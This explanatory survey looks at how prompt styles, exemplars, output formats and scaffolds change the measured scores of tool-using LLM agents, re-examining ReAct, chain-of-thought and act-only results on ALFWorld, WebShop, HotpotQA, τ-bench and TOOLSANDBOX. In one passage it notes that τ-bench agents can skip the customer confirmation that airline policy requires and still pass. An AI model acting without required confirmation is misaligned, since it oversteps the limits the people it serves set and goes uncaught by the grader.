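# How prompt design changes the measured performance of tool-using LLM agents

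## What a prompt contains and how it enters an agent's score

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling programs (a search engine, a database query, a code interpreter) and reading what they return. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a test of success for each, and the usual score is the share of tasks the agent completes. That score depends on both the model and the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts work. Some prompts only state the goal. Others spell out every rule, ask the model to reason in writing first, or prescribe a pattern in which reasoning and tool calls alternate. When one of these methods raises a benchmark score by several points, the gain can come from the method itself, the experimenters' particular wording, or luck.

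### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model emits a request and some other program carries it out. One attempt at a task runs as follows:

1. A program sends the model the prompt, with the task and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes an output. If it needs a tool, the output contains a tool call: the tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.
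3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far.
4. The model receives the whole text again, now longer, and writes its next output.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes an output with no tool call, or reaches a limit on steps or length.
6. A grader scores the attempt.

The model's input at every step includes the prompt and everything the model has written since, so one sentence in the prompt can change the first tool call and, through that call's result, all the later ones. It can also determine whether the model calls a tool at all. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a tool that counts the heavy atoms in a molecule and asked it for that number in five different wordings. Under four of them, the model called the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which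 showed the molecule before the question, the model counted the atoms in prose, reached its length limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong.

Graders differ in what they evaluate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a customer-service benchmark built around checking the outcome, with a second language model playing the customer. An attempt scores 1 if the final database matches the single correct one and the agent's replies contain every fact the customer needed, and 0 otherwise.

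Under such a grader, good reasoning doesn't raise the score unless it changes a tool call or a reply. Some good conduct doesn't raise it either. The airline and retail policies in τ-bench require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before certain actions, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip this step and still pass. A prompt that made agents more careful about asking for confirmation would therefore show no gain on the benchmark.

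### The parts of a prompt

Five parts of an agent's prompt can vary. The system instructions are standing text about the agent's role and rules; in τ-bench, they are the company's policy document. The tool descriptions give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The task text is the only part that changes from task to task, and it usually fills a slot in a fixed text called a prompt template. Exemplars are solved examples. The output-format clause is an instruction such as "end with a line that begins ANSWER". This clause can affect the score, because a grader that reads only that line will mark a correct answer wrong if the model puts it elsewhere.

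Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like code. Anthropic's *Define tools* says their level of detail is by far the most important factor in how well its models use tools. Its bad example is a stock-price tool described only as "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good version adds which exchanges the tool covers, when to use it, what currency it returns and what it leaves out. The page gives no measurements, so this is only a vendor's advice. Vendors also give different advice about including examples in prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends them as one of the most reliable ways to steer a model's output, while OpenAI's *Function calling* warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long internal chain of reasoning without being asked.

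Experimenters don't always control the full text a model receives. When a developer supplies tools through Anthropic's API, the API builds a system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions and whatever the developer wrote. OpenAI's API also inserts the tool definitions into the system message. As a result, the two companies' models can receive different text even when an experimenter gives them the same prompt.

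### Three styles, one task

A detailed task description spells out rules, steps, constraints or the expected output instead of only stating the goal. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method by placing worked solutions between the question and answer in a prompt's examples, using models without tools. ReAct prompting, introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), alternates written thoughts, tool calls and tool results.

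Let A be the set of actions an agent can take in its environment, and L the set of all possible pieces of text. ReAct expands the agent's options from A to A ∪ L, and calls an element of L a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no result. It can help the agent only by becoming part of the text that the model reads from the next step on.

A small task shows how the styles differ. It is a simplified variant of an airline case in τ-bench, without the conversation. The task text reads: "The holder of reservation R417, a flight to Los Angeles on 20 May, wants to fly to San Francisco that day instead. If the booking cannot be changed, cancel it and make a new one. It is now 15:00 on 15 May." The agent has tools to read a reservation, read the fare rules, search for flights, and change, cancel or book. The database lists R417 as a basic economy ticket booked at 18:00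 on 14 May. The fare rules forbid changes to basic economy tickets but allow a full refund within 24 hours of booking. The change tool does not check the fare class, so an agent can make a forbidden change without getting an error.

| Style | Text added to the task | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed task description | "Look up the fare class first. Basic economy tickets cannot be changed. They can be cancelled for a full refund within 24 hours of booking. Cancel before you rebook, and finish by stating the refund and the new reservation number." | Tool calls, then a closing message with the two items |
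| Chain-of-thought prompting | "Before you do anything, think the request through step by step in writing. Then carry it out." | A plan full of ifs: find the fare class, check whether it allows changes, and if it does not, check the refund deadline. Then tool calls |
| ReAct prompting | "Work in rounds. In each round, write a thought about what you know and what to do next, make one tool call, and read the result." | A thought before every call. After reading the booking and the rules: 21 hours have passed, so a change is out but three hours remain to cancel for a refund |

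Only the detailed version includes the refund rule. With the other two, the model has to find the rule itself, and reasoning in writing is meant to make that more likely. A more detailed prompt can therefore raise the score by giving the model information it lacked. When Yao and colleagues deleted the airline's policy from the τ-bench system prompt, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The drop is unsurprising, since nobody could guess many of those rules, and it is weak evidence on whether longer instructions help a model that already has the facts.

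The other two styles differ in when the reasoning happens. A chain of thought written before the first call has to cover cases that looking up the booking would rule out. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) turned ReAct exemplars for a household game into chain-of-thought ones by moving all the thoughts to the front. They had to remove the specific objects and locations, because an agent at the start of the game could not yet know them.

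The choice of baseline matters just as much. The natural baseline for ReAct is act-only prompting, which keeps the loop of calls and results but omits the written thoughts. Yao and colleagues produced it by deleting the thoughts from their ReAct exemplars, and ReAct scored higher on all four of their benchmarks. For their chain-of-thought baseline, they deleted the calls and results instead. That comparison changes two things at once, since the chain-of-thought model also lost access to Wikipedia.

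With recent models, an act-only baseline without any reasoning may not exist. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, current Claude models reason between tool calls automatically, and on several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, developers cannot turn this off. On some models, a request to include that reasoning in the visible reply may be refused. Anthropic now lists hand-written chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback for when built-in reasoning is off. If a ReAct prompt improves such a model's score only slightly, one plausible reason is that the model was already doing similar reasoning in the baseline, hidden from the visible output.

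### Native tool calling, plain text and the scaffold

The table does not specify the format of a tool call. In native tool calling, the model returns the call in a structured format that its developer trained it to use, and the program reads the fields directly. In a plain-text loop, the model writes something like "Action: cancel R417" in ordinary prose, and the program has to find and interpret that line. If the line is misspelt or misplaced, the program may miss the call. Plain-text calling was once standard. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents an old format that defined the tools inside the prompt, and warns that this format may perform worse than its structured replacement.

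The original ReAct was a plain-text method, so comparing it with native calling measures the combined effect of its thoughts and its plain-text format. That comparison can't show whether the thoughts helped or hurt. τ-bench compared native calling with plain-text ReAct and with plain-text act-only prompting, which omits the thoughts. Native calling did best with the strongest models, but ReAct did better than act-only prompting.

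Native calling still depends on the prompt, because the tool definitions reach the model as text and their exact form can matter. Anthropic reports that Claude calls certain tools more reliably through the definitions it was trained on than through custom equivalents.

The scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, control loop, memory and limits. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together, and changing another part of the harness can change the score even if the prompt stays the same. Limits are the simplest example. τ-bench stops an agent after 30 actions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski allowed six calls and, for the molecule questions, 256 tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's input and output). Thoughts use up tokens, so a tight length limit constrains ReAct more than it constrains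 act-only prompting.

### When a gain survives

Let w stand for a wording, one of several versions of an instruction that ask for the same thing. The gain of a method under that wording is

g(w) = score of the method under w − score of the baseline under w

with the model, the tasks and the rest of the scaffold held fixed. Most papers report g for a single w.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method scores 62, 58, 60, 49 and 61 under five wordings, and its baseline scores 55, 54, 57, 53 and 56. The gains are 7, 4, 3, −4 and 5 points, an average of three. Testing only the first wording would show a seven-point gain, while testing only the fourth would show a four-point loss. A gain survives rewording if it averages above zero across reasonable wordings and rarely changes sign. Both conditions are needed because one very favourable wording can make the average positive, and four tiny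 gains with one large loss would pass a count of signs. In this example the average is positive, but one wording in five reverses the result, so the gain survives only weakly.

The weak point in this definition is the word "reasonable", since someone determined to break a method can always find a wording that does. A sensible set contains roughly the wordings that competent developers might have written for the same job, and any result is relative to that set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say the same about their own measurements, which concern a closely related quantity, the difference between two models' scores under w rather than two methods' scores.

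The effect of a wording change also depends on where the wording appears. Changing text that both arms share, such as the task template, can move both scores, while changing the method's own instruction, such as the ReAct sentence in the table, leaves the baseline score unchanged. The choice of exemplars can also affect the comparison. Wei and colleagues ran an early check of this on arithmetic problems. Three people independently wrote the reasoning steps, one of them also wrote a terser version, and three further prompts used exemplars drawn at random from an existing dataset. Scores varied, but every version beat the prompt without reasoning by a wide margin, at least for single answers from a model without tools.

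### Three sources of change

An agent's score is an average over attempts. Each attempt gives the agent one task with one wording of the prompt, and the agent can repeat the same combination over several runs. Two scores can differ because of the wording, the tasks, or variation between runs.

Results vary more between runs than newcomers tend to expect. In τ-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was under 25%. The runs differed only in the sampled text of the conversation, mostly the simulated customer's side. Setting the model to always pick the most probable token does not eliminate this variation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated several of their tests with this setting, up to 7% of the answers changed on multiple-choice questions and 49% changed in one test on financial tables. Many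 of these changes cancelled out, so the score differences between models moved much less. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models reject any change to the sampling settings, so repeating a test is the only way to find out how much their scores vary.

The choice of tasks also affects the score, as the same τ-bench figures show. If every retail task had the same 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen about 2% of the time. The measured figure is far higher because the agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly never at others, so a different draw of tasks would have produced a different score. The airline half of τ-bench has only 50 tasks. With one run per task, the usual 95% margin of error for a score near 35% is about 13 points either way. Running the method and the baseline on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in the gain, because a hard task lowers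 both scores. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw a new list of tasks at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recompute the gain. They repeat this about a thousand times to see how much the gain varies.

Neither procedure varies the wording. Running one prompt a hundred times on ten thousand tasks gives a very precise estimate of g(w) for that wording, but it doesn't show what g would be if a colleague had written the instruction.

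## Experiments that take ReAct prompts apart

ReAct is the easiest of the three styles to test one part at a time, because an experimenter can delete its thoughts, move them or swap its exemplars without changing the rest of the prompt. Yao and colleagues ran the first such tests when they introduced the method in 2022. They used PaLM-540B, a Google model that is no longer available, and it learned each task only from exemplars in the prompt.

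Yao and colleagues used two of their four benchmarks, HotpotQA and FEVER, to test knowledge. HotpotQA questions need two or more Wikipedia passages to answer. In FEVER, the agent must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to settle it. The agent could search for a page and read its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues wrote six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for FEVER from randomly drawn training cases, then removed parts of them to make the competing prompts. The standard prompt kept only the questions and answers.

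| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |

The gain over act-only prompting was 1.7 points on one benchmark and 2.0 on the other. On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than the standard prompt, which had neither thoughts nor tools. And 1.7 points is not much. When Yao and colleagues scored ReAct again on a random subset of 500 HotpotQA questions, with the same model, it got 29.4% instead of 27.4%, so a change of questions moved the score by more than the thoughts had. (A shared set of questions makes the gain itself steadier than either score, but nobody published the figures needed to say by how much.)

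The best results came from combining ReAct with chain-of-thought voting. When ReAct ran out of steps, the agent took a majority vote over 21 separately sampled chains of thought, which raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%. The vote alone scored 33.4%, so most of the improvement over plain ReAct came from sampling many answers.

The team also read and labelled 200 transcripts by hand, and these are more informative than the scores. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures on HotpotQA and none of the ReAct failures. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, against 16% for chain-of-thought, and a common one was a loop in which the model repeated the same thoughts and calls. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. Access to Wikipedia fixed the problem of invention but brought more reasoning errors and failed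 searches, which would explain why the total scores were so close.

### Six prompts for a household game

The large gains came from the other two benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct completed 40.0% of the purchases and act-only prompting 30.1%. ALFWorld, which later critics went back to, is a text game in which the agent does chores in a simulated house. The six types of chore are putting an object somewhere, cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere (three separate types), examining an object under a lamp, and putting two objects somewhere. The agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1". It also types its thoughts as commands, which begin with "think:", and the game replies "OK."

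Yao and colleagues wrote three exemplars for each type of chore and put two in each prompt, which gave six prompts counting both orders. They ran each prompt and an act-only counterpart on 134 games. ReAct's success rate averaged 57% and ranged from 48% to 71%, while the best act-only run reached 45%. ReAct beat its act-only counterpart in all six pairs, with relative gains of 33% to 90%. This result meets the standard of a positive average gain with few changes of sign.

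The commonly quoted comparison, 71% against 45%, overstates the gap between ReAct and act-only prompting. Each prompt covers one type of chore, and the six overall scores depend on an arbitrary grouping, since the first prompt for heating has no connection to the first prompt for cleaning. Yao and colleagues also give the best score for each type separately, and *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists how many of the 134 games belong to each type. Combining the two, the best ReAct prompts solve 101 games, or 75%, and the best act-only prompts solve 85, or 63%. With well-chosen exemplars on both sides, the gap is 12 points instead of 26. Yao and colleagues do not report the average act-only score, but the relative gains put it somewhere near 35%, so act-only prompting seems to have depended heavily on good exemplars, and part of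 the benefit of ReAct's thoughts was protection against bad ones.

The six prompts that Yao and colleagues tested support a narrower claim than their description of ReAct as "robust to prompt selections". The exemplars changed, but the instruction above them stayed the same. One team wrote all the exemplars in the same format, with the same kinds of thought, and every exemplar showed the same type of chore as the test game. Even within those limits, ReAct's score varied by 23 points, about as much as its average lead over act-only prompting.

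The paper's one test of what the thoughts contain found that the content mattered, at least for PaLM. The team rewrote the exemplars so that each thought only restated the goal and the current subgoal, removing any reasoning about when a subgoal was complete, which one came next, or where an object might be. The average fell from 57% to 48% and the best run from 71% to 53%.

Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on GPT-3, using the exemplars that had worked best for PaLM, and it scored 78.4% on ALFWorld. They report no act-only score for GPT-3, so this result doesn't show whether ReAct improved on acting alone. In their code repository, they also report that GPT-3 scored 54% on FEVER, compared with 62.2% for PaLM, and remark that the two models are better at different tasks.

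### The re-test

Verma and colleagues returned to ALFWorld in April and May 2024 with the original code and four newer models. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct were assigned all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus cost more, so they played 60, ten of each type. Apart from one extra instruction for Claude, the researchers changed only the exemplars.

Some versions changed the thoughts in the exemplars. The thoughts-first version, which is the chain-of-thought rewrite from the previous section, put one long thought at the start of each exemplar. A second version of this also replaced the names of things with phrases like "the object" and "the desired location". The placebo version replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The reversed version kept the content of the thoughts but reversed the order of the sentences, so the exemplar's agent said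 it needed to take the apple before saying it had found one. In the failures version, the exemplar's agent made two impossible moves, and the game returned a message that nothing happened. A variant added a thought after each failure to explain it.

The remaining changes varied how closely the exemplars resembled the test game. Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names in the exemplars with synonyms (cabinet became cupboard) while the game kept the old words. They changed the exemplar's goal location and padded the exemplar with pointless repeated searches. They wrote exemplars in which the agent walks straight to the right place without searching. They also took exemplars from other types of chore, replacing one of the two, replacing both, or giving the model one exemplar of every type.

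| Success on ALFWorld (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct as published | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts first, names removed | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures added | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failures with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
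| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| New goal location, repeated searching | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One exemplar from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both exemplars from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One exemplar of every type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance comes from the close similarity between exemplar and task, not from the placement or content of the thoughts. They also think the model is doing something closer to retrieval than to reasoning. The table does not support these claims equally well.

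### Moving the thoughts to the front

All three GPT models did better with the thoughts first, and Claude did slightly worse. Whether a 20-point rise means much depends on the number of games, so it is worth working one case through. GPT-4 solved 14 of 60 games with ReAct and 26 of 60 with the thoughts first. The standard error of the difference between two independent shares is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

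With p₁ = 14/60, p₂ = 26/60 and 60 games each, the standard error of the difference is 0.084, or 8.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 16.5 points, on either side of the 20-point difference, so the true improvement could be as small as 3.5 points or as large as 36.5.

That calculation treats the two sets of games as unrelated, though both prompts presumably faced the same 60. A better method uses the number of games that each prompt solved and the other didn't, which the paper doesn't report. Those counts must still fall between two extremes. The interval would narrow to about 10 to 30 points if the thoughts-first prompt solved every game that ReAct solved and twelve more, and widen to about 0 to 40 if the two prompts solved no games in common.

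There has been a second attempt. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, published a longer version of the study in a peer-reviewed journal, with more baselines and a new set of GPT-4 runs. GPT-4 went from 26.7% to 40.0% this time. The same unpaired formula gives an interval from −3 to 30 points. (Which GPT-4 is which is unclear. The first version names the June 2023 snapshot of the model. The journal version lists the same scores under the March 2023 snapshot and gives the June one its own row.)

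The GPT-3.5 results also contain unexplained discrepancies. Bhambri and colleagues report a ReAct score of 50.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, up from 44.7% in the first version. The thoughts-first improvement is 17 points against the old baseline, with an interval from about 5 to 29, but 11 points against the new one, with an interval that just includes zero. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the score of 46.6% matches 28 wins out of 60 but no whole number of wins out of 134, while the ReAct score of 27.6% matches 37 out of 134. The study's most quoted contrast may therefore compare a run of 60 games with one of 134, though even then the interval for the difference stays above zero. The journal version prints 95% intervals for the altered prompts, but their width fits 100 games, which no model played, and they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude.

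Still, the GPT models' scores all moved in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for interleaving. In this game, with these models, thoughts between the actions were not needed. Bhambri and colleagues print a transcript that suggests how such thoughts can hurt performance. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent picked up the pencil, reached an empty shelf, and reasoned that because the shelf was empty, it should find another. It repeated this at shelf after shelf and never finished the task. When the thoughts came first, the model wrote one plan and carried it out.

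### Placebo thoughts and the missing baseline

Claude's score fell from 56.6% (34 games) to 30% (18 games) with placebo thoughts, and the unpaired confidence interval for the drop runs from about 10 to 44 points. A drop that large goes against the claim that performance is "minimally influenced" by what the thoughts contain. Verma and colleagues mention it, but their conclusion doesn't account for it. Claude was also the only one of the four models for which the published ReAct prompt worked reasonably well, so if thoughts helped any model in this study, one would expect it to be Claude.

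The placebo barely changed the GPT models' performance, or improved it. This result is hard to interpret because a placebo shows whether a treatment's active ingredient matters only if the treatment beats no treatment. The 2024 version couldn't test that because it had no act-only arm, which Bhambri and colleagues later added.

| Success on ALFWorld (%) | Act-only | ReAct | Placebo thoughts | Failures added |
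|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 30 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 41 | 47 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 30 | 53.3 |

The act-only comparison is the most important addition to the study. GPT-4 solved 42 of 60 games without any thoughts and 16 with them, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Since the real thoughts hurt GPT-4's performance, it is not surprising that the placebo did as well as they did. With Claude, ReAct solved eight more games than act-only, and the placebo solved eight fewer than act-only. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, since each interval runs from about −4 to 31 points, but both fit the usual view that relevant thoughts help a little and irrelevant ones hurt.

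The act-only column also changes how the failures test should be interpreted. The exemplar that Verma and colleagues print for this test contains two mistakes and no thoughts, so its natural baseline is act-only prompting. Against that baseline, the four models' scores change by +9, +3, −10 and +10 points. Verma and colleagues read the test as one of guidance, since exemplars that show mistakes give the model less guidance about what to do next than ReAct's thoughts do, yet most of the scores held up or rose. But GPT-4's jump from 23.3% to 50% in the first version probably came more from removing the thoughts than from learning from the mistakes.

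After GPT-3.5-Instruct wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 40% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that the models cannot act on their own thoughts. They may be right, but they do not report how often actions that followed other actions were invalid, so readers cannot tell whether the thoughts had anything to do with the errors.

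### Exemplars from another task

When both exemplars came from another type of chore, every model fell to between 0% and 6.6%. Claude went from solving 34 games to solving 4, a difference that is clear without a confidence interval. A single relevant exemplar often prevented this drop. With one suitable and one unsuitable exemplar, Claude stayed at 60% and GPT-3.5-Turbo at 28.3%, while GPT-3.5-Instruct dropped to 17.9%. With one exemplar of each type, the three models that could fit them all in the prompt stayed close to their baselines.

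Verma and colleagues chose the substitute exemplars arbitrarily. Heating chores got exemplars of simple placing, cleaning chores got cooling, cooling chores got placing two objects, and lamp chores got cleaning. They argue that an agent that reasons should have little trouble with this, because the chores share up to 80% of their actions. But the actions that differ may be the whole problem, because the prompt has no list of commands and the model can only learn the game's vocabulary from the exemplars. The placing exemplar that they print uses only the verbs go, open, take and put. ALFWorld has a separate command for heating, with its own syntax. An agent that has seen only placing exemplars has to guess that command, and even a person who reasons well could fail the same test.

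The percentages reported for two smaller experiments with GPT-3.5-Instruct don't match the games described. As described, the exemplars in both experiments show every verb the agent needs, so a missing verb could not explain a drop in success. In one, the exemplars showed how to place one object and the test was to place two, and success fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the exemplars showed heating and the test was simple placing, and success fell from 18% to 0%. But no number of wins in the 17 two-object games gives 9%, and none in the 24 simple placing games gives 18%. The first pair of percentages does fit 23 heating games and the second fits 17 two-object games, which are the pairings in the main experiment. If those were the games used, the first result is another case of a missing verb, and only the second, a fall from three wins to none, bears on reasoning. A cleaner test would list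 the commands above the exemplars and then swap the exemplars.

The synonym test has a more obvious fault, which is that it replaced strings of letters even inside longer words. One substitution evidently turned "pen" into "ballpointpen", so the agent in the printed exemplar types "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" instead of "open refrigerator 1". It later notices a "saucepanato", originally a "potato". GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop from 27.6% to 1.6% may show that it can't cope with synonyms, but it may also show that the model copied a command the game doesn't recognise. Curiously, the results for GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude hardly fell.

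Whatever the cause, ReAct is not the only prompt that depends on matching exemplars. When Verma and colleagues repeated the swap with the thoughts-first prompt on GPT-3.5-Turbo, its score fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. They did not repeat it with act-only prompting, so the experiment shows that ReAct's score is fragile but not how the swap affects its gain over act-only prompting. Both prompts share exemplars, so a mismatched pair can lower both scores, and the gain could grow, shrink or stay the same.

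### Low baselines

GPT-3 scored 78.4% on ALFWorld with ReAct in 2022. In the re-test, four later models scored between 23.3% and 56.6% with essentially the same prompt. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that ReAct does not carry over to newer models and that the original result is hard to reproduce. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) also reports difficulty reproducing it. However, *TRAD* (2024) measured ReAct at about 90% on the same benchmark.

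Part of the spread comes from output format. With the original prompt, every Claude model scored 0% because it wrapped its commands in extra words. Verma and colleagues then added an instruction to give one action at a time, always start with the action and leave out any extra information. This raised Claude 3 Opus's score to 56.6% but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's to 1%. Claude's ReAct result therefore comes from a prompt whose instruction discourages the thoughts that fill its exemplars.

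In the most extreme case, Bhambri and colleagues recorded 0% for GPT-4o under every prompt, including act-only, because it kept putting justifications before its commands and the program could not read them. They chose not to write a more tolerant parser because the other models had not had one. That choice is consistent, but the resulting score measures how well the model's output fits the parser. By contrast, GPT-4o with ReAct averaged 79.4% on 134 unseen ALFWorld games in *ReSpAct* (2024). Some newer models also have formatting problems. *Embodied Task Planning* reports no ReAct score for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1 because the game rejected their malformed commands.

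We can learn little from WebShop, the journal version's other addition, for a similar reason. Every model scored below 10% under every prompt, whereas PaLM had scored 40% with ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly sampled shopping requests no longer resembled the exemplar. That can hardly be the full explanation, because the original prompt also had a single exemplar and was tested on 500 different requests. When nearly every attempt fails, a prompt can't lower the score much further, and the differences between prompts shrink to a few purchases. GPT-4, for example, succeeded on four of 50 requests (8%) with act-only prompting and two (4%) with ReAct.

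Yao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their original paper states that they evaluated ALFWorld with separate prompts for each type of chore, and they never claimed to have tested exemplars from another type. The two teams' results on act-only prompting do conflict, but this may be because they used different models, since adding thoughts improved PaLM's performance and worsened GPT-4's.

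### What removing one component can show

This kind of experiment is called an ablation. Researchers remove or alter one component, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score changes. If the score doesn't fall, that component was unnecessary for that model, on those tasks, with everything else still in place. The last condition matters because components can substitute for each other. An agent might need either a plan at the start or thoughts between its actions, but not both. Removing one would then look harmless even if removing both would lower the score. Verma and colleagues mostly made one change at a time, so only the act-only arm in the journal version removes all the thoughts and changes nothing else. A lower score is also ambiguous, because the edit may have broken something besides its target, as the mangled verb shows.

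These results do not automatically transfer to other tasks. Moving thoughts to the front suits ALFWorld because the plan (look in likely places, take the object, put it where it belongs) hardly depends on what the agent finds. Bhambri and colleagues say the rearrangement works only because the game does not change while the agent plays. It is less suited to the airline case in the previous section, where the right action depends on a booking time that the agent has to look up. Verma and colleagues deliberately kept to one game and say that other reasoning problems need their own tests.

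*ReflAct* (2025) repeats the experiment on ALFWorld with later models, comparing prompts with no thoughts, with a plan at the first step only, and with ReAct's thoughts throughout. GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no thoughts, 85.8% with the plan and 85.1% with ReAct. GPT-4o-mini scored 43.3%, 59.0% and 53.0%. The initial plan did at least as well as thoughts throughout, which agrees with Verma and colleagues' finding on where to place thoughts. Both models also did better with ReAct's thoughts than with none, the opposite of the GPT-4 result. However, the difference for GPT-4o is nine points, and assuming the usual 134 games, its unpaired confidence interval just includes zero.

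## Reasoning prompts compared on newer models and tool benchmarks

GPT-4o's nine-point gain was on ALFWorld, a game played with typed commands. Native tool calling and built-in reasoning could each make a ReAct prompt less useful.

### A two-sentence prompt against ReAct

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around a simulated phone. Its 34 tools handle things such as messages, reminders and settings, and some depend on others. For example, a text message fails if cellular service is off, and the agent can't turn service on while the phone is in low battery mode. GPT-4o simulates the user. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matches a list of milestones, which are events that must happen along the way. An attempt scores zero if the agent does something forbidden, such as calling a tool with an invented date.

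Lu and colleagues compared a ReAct prompt with the standard prompt on four models. The standard prompt only tells the agent not to guess the values it passes to tools, and to ask when a request is ambiguous.

| Average score | Minimal prompt | ReAct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 73.6 | +0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 69.3 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 65.2 | +0.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 63.7 | −0.1 |

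The models' ranking stayed the same, though only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet had scores close enough for changes this small to reorder them. A gain of 0.9 points could well be noise, since the gains are reported without margins of error and the sample is effectively smaller than 1,032 scenarios. Those scenarios appear to be 129 tasks in eight versions each, some with extra tools as distractions and some with vaguer tool descriptions.

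Lu and colleagues think ReAct added so little because the agent already gets much of the benefit by seeing error messages, trying again and checking details with the user, which amounts to a reasoning process. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the feedback. It also can't fully explain the result, because act-only agents in the original ReAct experiments got feedback from the game too, and adding thoughts still helped. Another possibility is that the minimal prompt did not rule out written reasoning, so some models may have reasoned in the baseline as well.

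### Removing the thoughts, benchmark by benchmark

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, compared ReAct with act-only prompting on three benchmarks from the 2022 paper: ALFWorld (which they call "Real-World" tasks), WebShop ("Web Shopping") and HotpotQA ("Knowledge QA"). They used 55 tasks of each type and tested two ordinary models and two reasoning models.

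| Success with thoughts / without (%), and gain from thoughts | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.6 / 76.4 (+7.3) | 70.9 / 78.2 (−7.3) | 27.3 / 30.9 (−3.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 / 83.6 (+10.9) | 70.9 / 87.3 (−16.4) | 30.9 / 32.7 (−1.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83.6 / 80.0 (+3.6) | 78.2 / 70.9 (+7.3) | 43.6 / 40.0 (+3.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 89.1 / 94.5 (−5.5) | 76.4 / 89.1 (−12.7) | 30.9 / 43.6 (−12.7) |

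Without thoughts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10.9 points lower on ALFWorld, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 7.3 points higher on WebShop. Each task is worth 1.8 points, so these are differences of six games and four purchases. Of the twelve differences, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on WebShop has an unpaired 95% interval that excludes zero. That interval runs from a 1-point to a 31-point gain from dropping the thoughts.

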